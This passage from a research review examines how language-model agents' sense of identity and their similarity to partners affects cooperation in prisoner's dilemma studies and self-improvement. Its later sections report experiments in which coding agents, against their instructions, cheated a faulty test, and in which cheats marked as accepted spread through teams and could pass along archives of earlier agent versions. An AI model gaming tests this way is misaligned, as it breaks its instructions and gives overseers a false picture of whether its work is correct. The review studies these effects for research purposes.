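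In a third study, the claim was true, because four copies of the same model played together for 50 games under each set of instructions. When told to seek the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points *more* per round if it read its own name, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more. The differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

A more basic problem is that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" means "a copy of you" only to a model that knows it is Claude Sonnet 4. In one game, Sonnet responded to the name by writing "this suggests I'm playing against another AI", so it seems not to have recognised itself. Long and Teplica also compared the model's own name only with the phrase "another AI agent". Without games in which GPT-4o is told it is playing against, say, Gemini, nobody can tell whether the models responded to their own name or to any name.

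### Whether identity matters or only likeness

A model might treat a copy of itself differently because the copy is in some sense "me", or only because the copy will probably make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these two reasons in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched, so the apparent loyalty to oneself was an effect of expecting the choices to match.

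Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether social identity needs separate information. If two partners are equally likely to match the model's choice and the label "you" makes no further difference, a joint model that estimates the likelihood of a match already contains all the information the model uses. The finding may not extend to models that have learned to favour their copies. In the experiment by Hao and Ho, training changed which systems a model treated as itself, and a model like that might favour a copy even if their choices were unrelated.

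Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, replaced the all-or-nothing label with a percentage. They told nine models that the other player's decision-making was from 0 to 100 per cent similar to theirs, in steps of 10, and had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

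That range makes sense if a model treats the score as the chance *p* that the other player will match its choice. The threshold then depends on what it expects when the choices don't match:

- If it expects the other player to defect in that case, cooperating yields 2*p* on average and defecting yields 1, so it should cooperate when *p* is above 50 per cent.
- If it expects the other player to do the opposite of what it does, the threshold is 75 per cent, as in the earlier example of twins with the same payoffs.

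Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the one about defection more often.

The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, often on the grounds that it could not influence the other player, as a causal decision theorist would argue. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score. Models given the same score may differ, as decision theorists do, in whether they treat similarity as a reason to cooperate.

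#### Misjudging who is similar

The models were much worse at distinguishing meaningful scores from meaningless ones. Kundu and colleagues told them which test each score came from, and some tests were deliberately worthless, such as one that compared the players' random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored the worthless scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Three models cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

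Models also overestimated their similarity to others. On a very hard exam, different models often gave different answers. When the similarity score reflected how often their answers agreed, they earned an average of 1.02 points in the game, barely more than for mutual defection. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were far higher, which raised the average to 1.62 points. An agent that trusts such judgements could be exploited by any partner that writes in a familiar style.

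So these models are weakest at estimating how similar another agent is. A separate identity component would help with this only if it contained better evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues mention a more recent experiment by Meulemans and others in which language models infer similarity from a history of interactions instead of reading a score. This is closer to what the joint-model theory describes.

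### Learning to cooperate with a joint model

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and reports experiments with small neural networks trained along the lines of that paper's theory. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. One kind of agent used a single network to predict the whole sequence of its own actions, observations and rewards. Another kind used a standard learning method without such a model. Half of the time, an agent played against another learner, and otherwise it played against a simple program with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

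Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. Playing against a variety of simple programs, they learned to work out during a game how their opponent played and to adapt to it. Adapting left them open to extortion, in which an opponent rewards and punishes an agent until it cooperates more than the opponent does. When two agents tried this on each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

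Weis and colleagues then told the agents at the start of each game who they were playing against, giving them either the program's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. These agents ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that never met the simple programs. An agent that is told who its opponent is never has to learn to infer it, so it does not become adaptable enough for the other agent to push it towards cooperation. Supplying identity as separate information made the outcome worse here, although the identity was the opponent's and not the agent's own.

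The experiment shows that agents with a joint model can learn to cooperate without a separate component for identity. It doesn't show that they need the joint model, since the agents without one cooperated too. Weis and colleagues didn't train an agent with separate models of itself and its environment, which would have been the most relevant comparison here. They also didn't test the most distinctive part of the theory, that an agent can cooperate because it takes its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent would do, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agents in the experiment cooperated because they influenced each other over many rounds.

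### Telling a model who it is

Other experiments change what a model is told about its identity. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), changing a model's assigned identity shifted its harmful choices about as much as changing its goal did. This is less surprising if the identity determines what counts as the model's survival, because changing the identity may then amount to changing the goal.

*Presume Competence* (2026) reports large effects from identity descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Across nine models, those described as agents in their own right went along with ethically doubtful requests 13 per cent of the time, down from 47 per cent, and made up facts in 0.4 per cent of responses, down from 6 per cent. These effects may not come from identity alone, because text that encourages a model to think of itself as a responsible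 agent may also encourage it to behave like one. A fairer comparison would use instructions that give the same encouragement without mentioning who the model is.

### How others' behaviour changes an agent's own

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody tells it anything about its identity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent did.

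If the coding agent predicted its own behaviour from its record of working alone, it would expect to cheat on about 7 problems in 100. That prediction would be badly wrong as soon as the agent joined a team with one successful cheat. To predict such an agent's behaviour, a self-model has to account for what the others on the team are doing. This is a strong practical argument for a joint model of the agent and its social surroundings.

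However, the agents' identification with their team was probably not why the cheating spread. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it, and when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did. Whose work it was mattered less than whether it had been accepted. When an extra line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading a single sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without that sentence. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, and the cheat also showed them a method that worked.

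Although some models were susceptible, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

### Whether social identity contributes to self-improvement

None of these experiments measures whether an agent with a better social identity becomes better at improving itself. Two come close enough to suggest how social identity and self-improvement could be connected.

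The agents with a joint model in the experiment by Weis and colleagues improve by building on predictions of their own behaviour. An agent first predicts how likely it is to take each action, then uses its model to estimate the future reward of each, and makes the better actions more likely:

new probability of an action ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × estimated reward)

The number β determines how strongly the agent favours higher rewards. Suppose β = 1 and the agent predicts a 40 per cent chance that it will cooperate, with an estimated reward of 2.5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Its new probability of cooperating is about 52 per cent. After playing this way, it retrains its model on the games to predict the improved behaviour. If the model learns this perfectly and the reward estimates stay the same, the next round raises the probability to 64 per cent.

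This is weak self-improvement, since the procedure never changes. The procedure includes the agent's prediction of itself, made by the same network that predicts its partner. But agents that learned without such a model also improved, so neither self-prediction nor a model of the partner was necessary. The experiment did not depend on the agent having a reputation, a role or a view about which copies count as itself.

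Vaid's results suggest a risk for coding agents that improve their own scaffolds. Such agents often read an archive of earlier versions and their scores, which is much like a shared record of accepted work. If version 12 raises its score by exploiting a faulty test, version 13 may copy the trick from the archive, whether it regards version 12 as a teammate or as its former self. The risk could depend heavily on how agents pass on their experience. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat in an earlier problem cheated in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or later models' training data.

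Researchers could test whether a separate social identity helps by giving three versions of the coding agent the same reviewer and the same budget for improving their scaffolds. The first version would keep its reputation, promises and lineage in a record about itself. The second would have the same facts scattered among its notes about the reviewer and the project, and the third would have none of them. Researchers would then compare how many good edits each version got approved, how often it kept its promises and how fast it improved over several generations. If the first two did equally well and the third did worse, the facts would matter but the separate record would not. If all three did equally well, social identity would contribute nothing to self-improvement in that setting.
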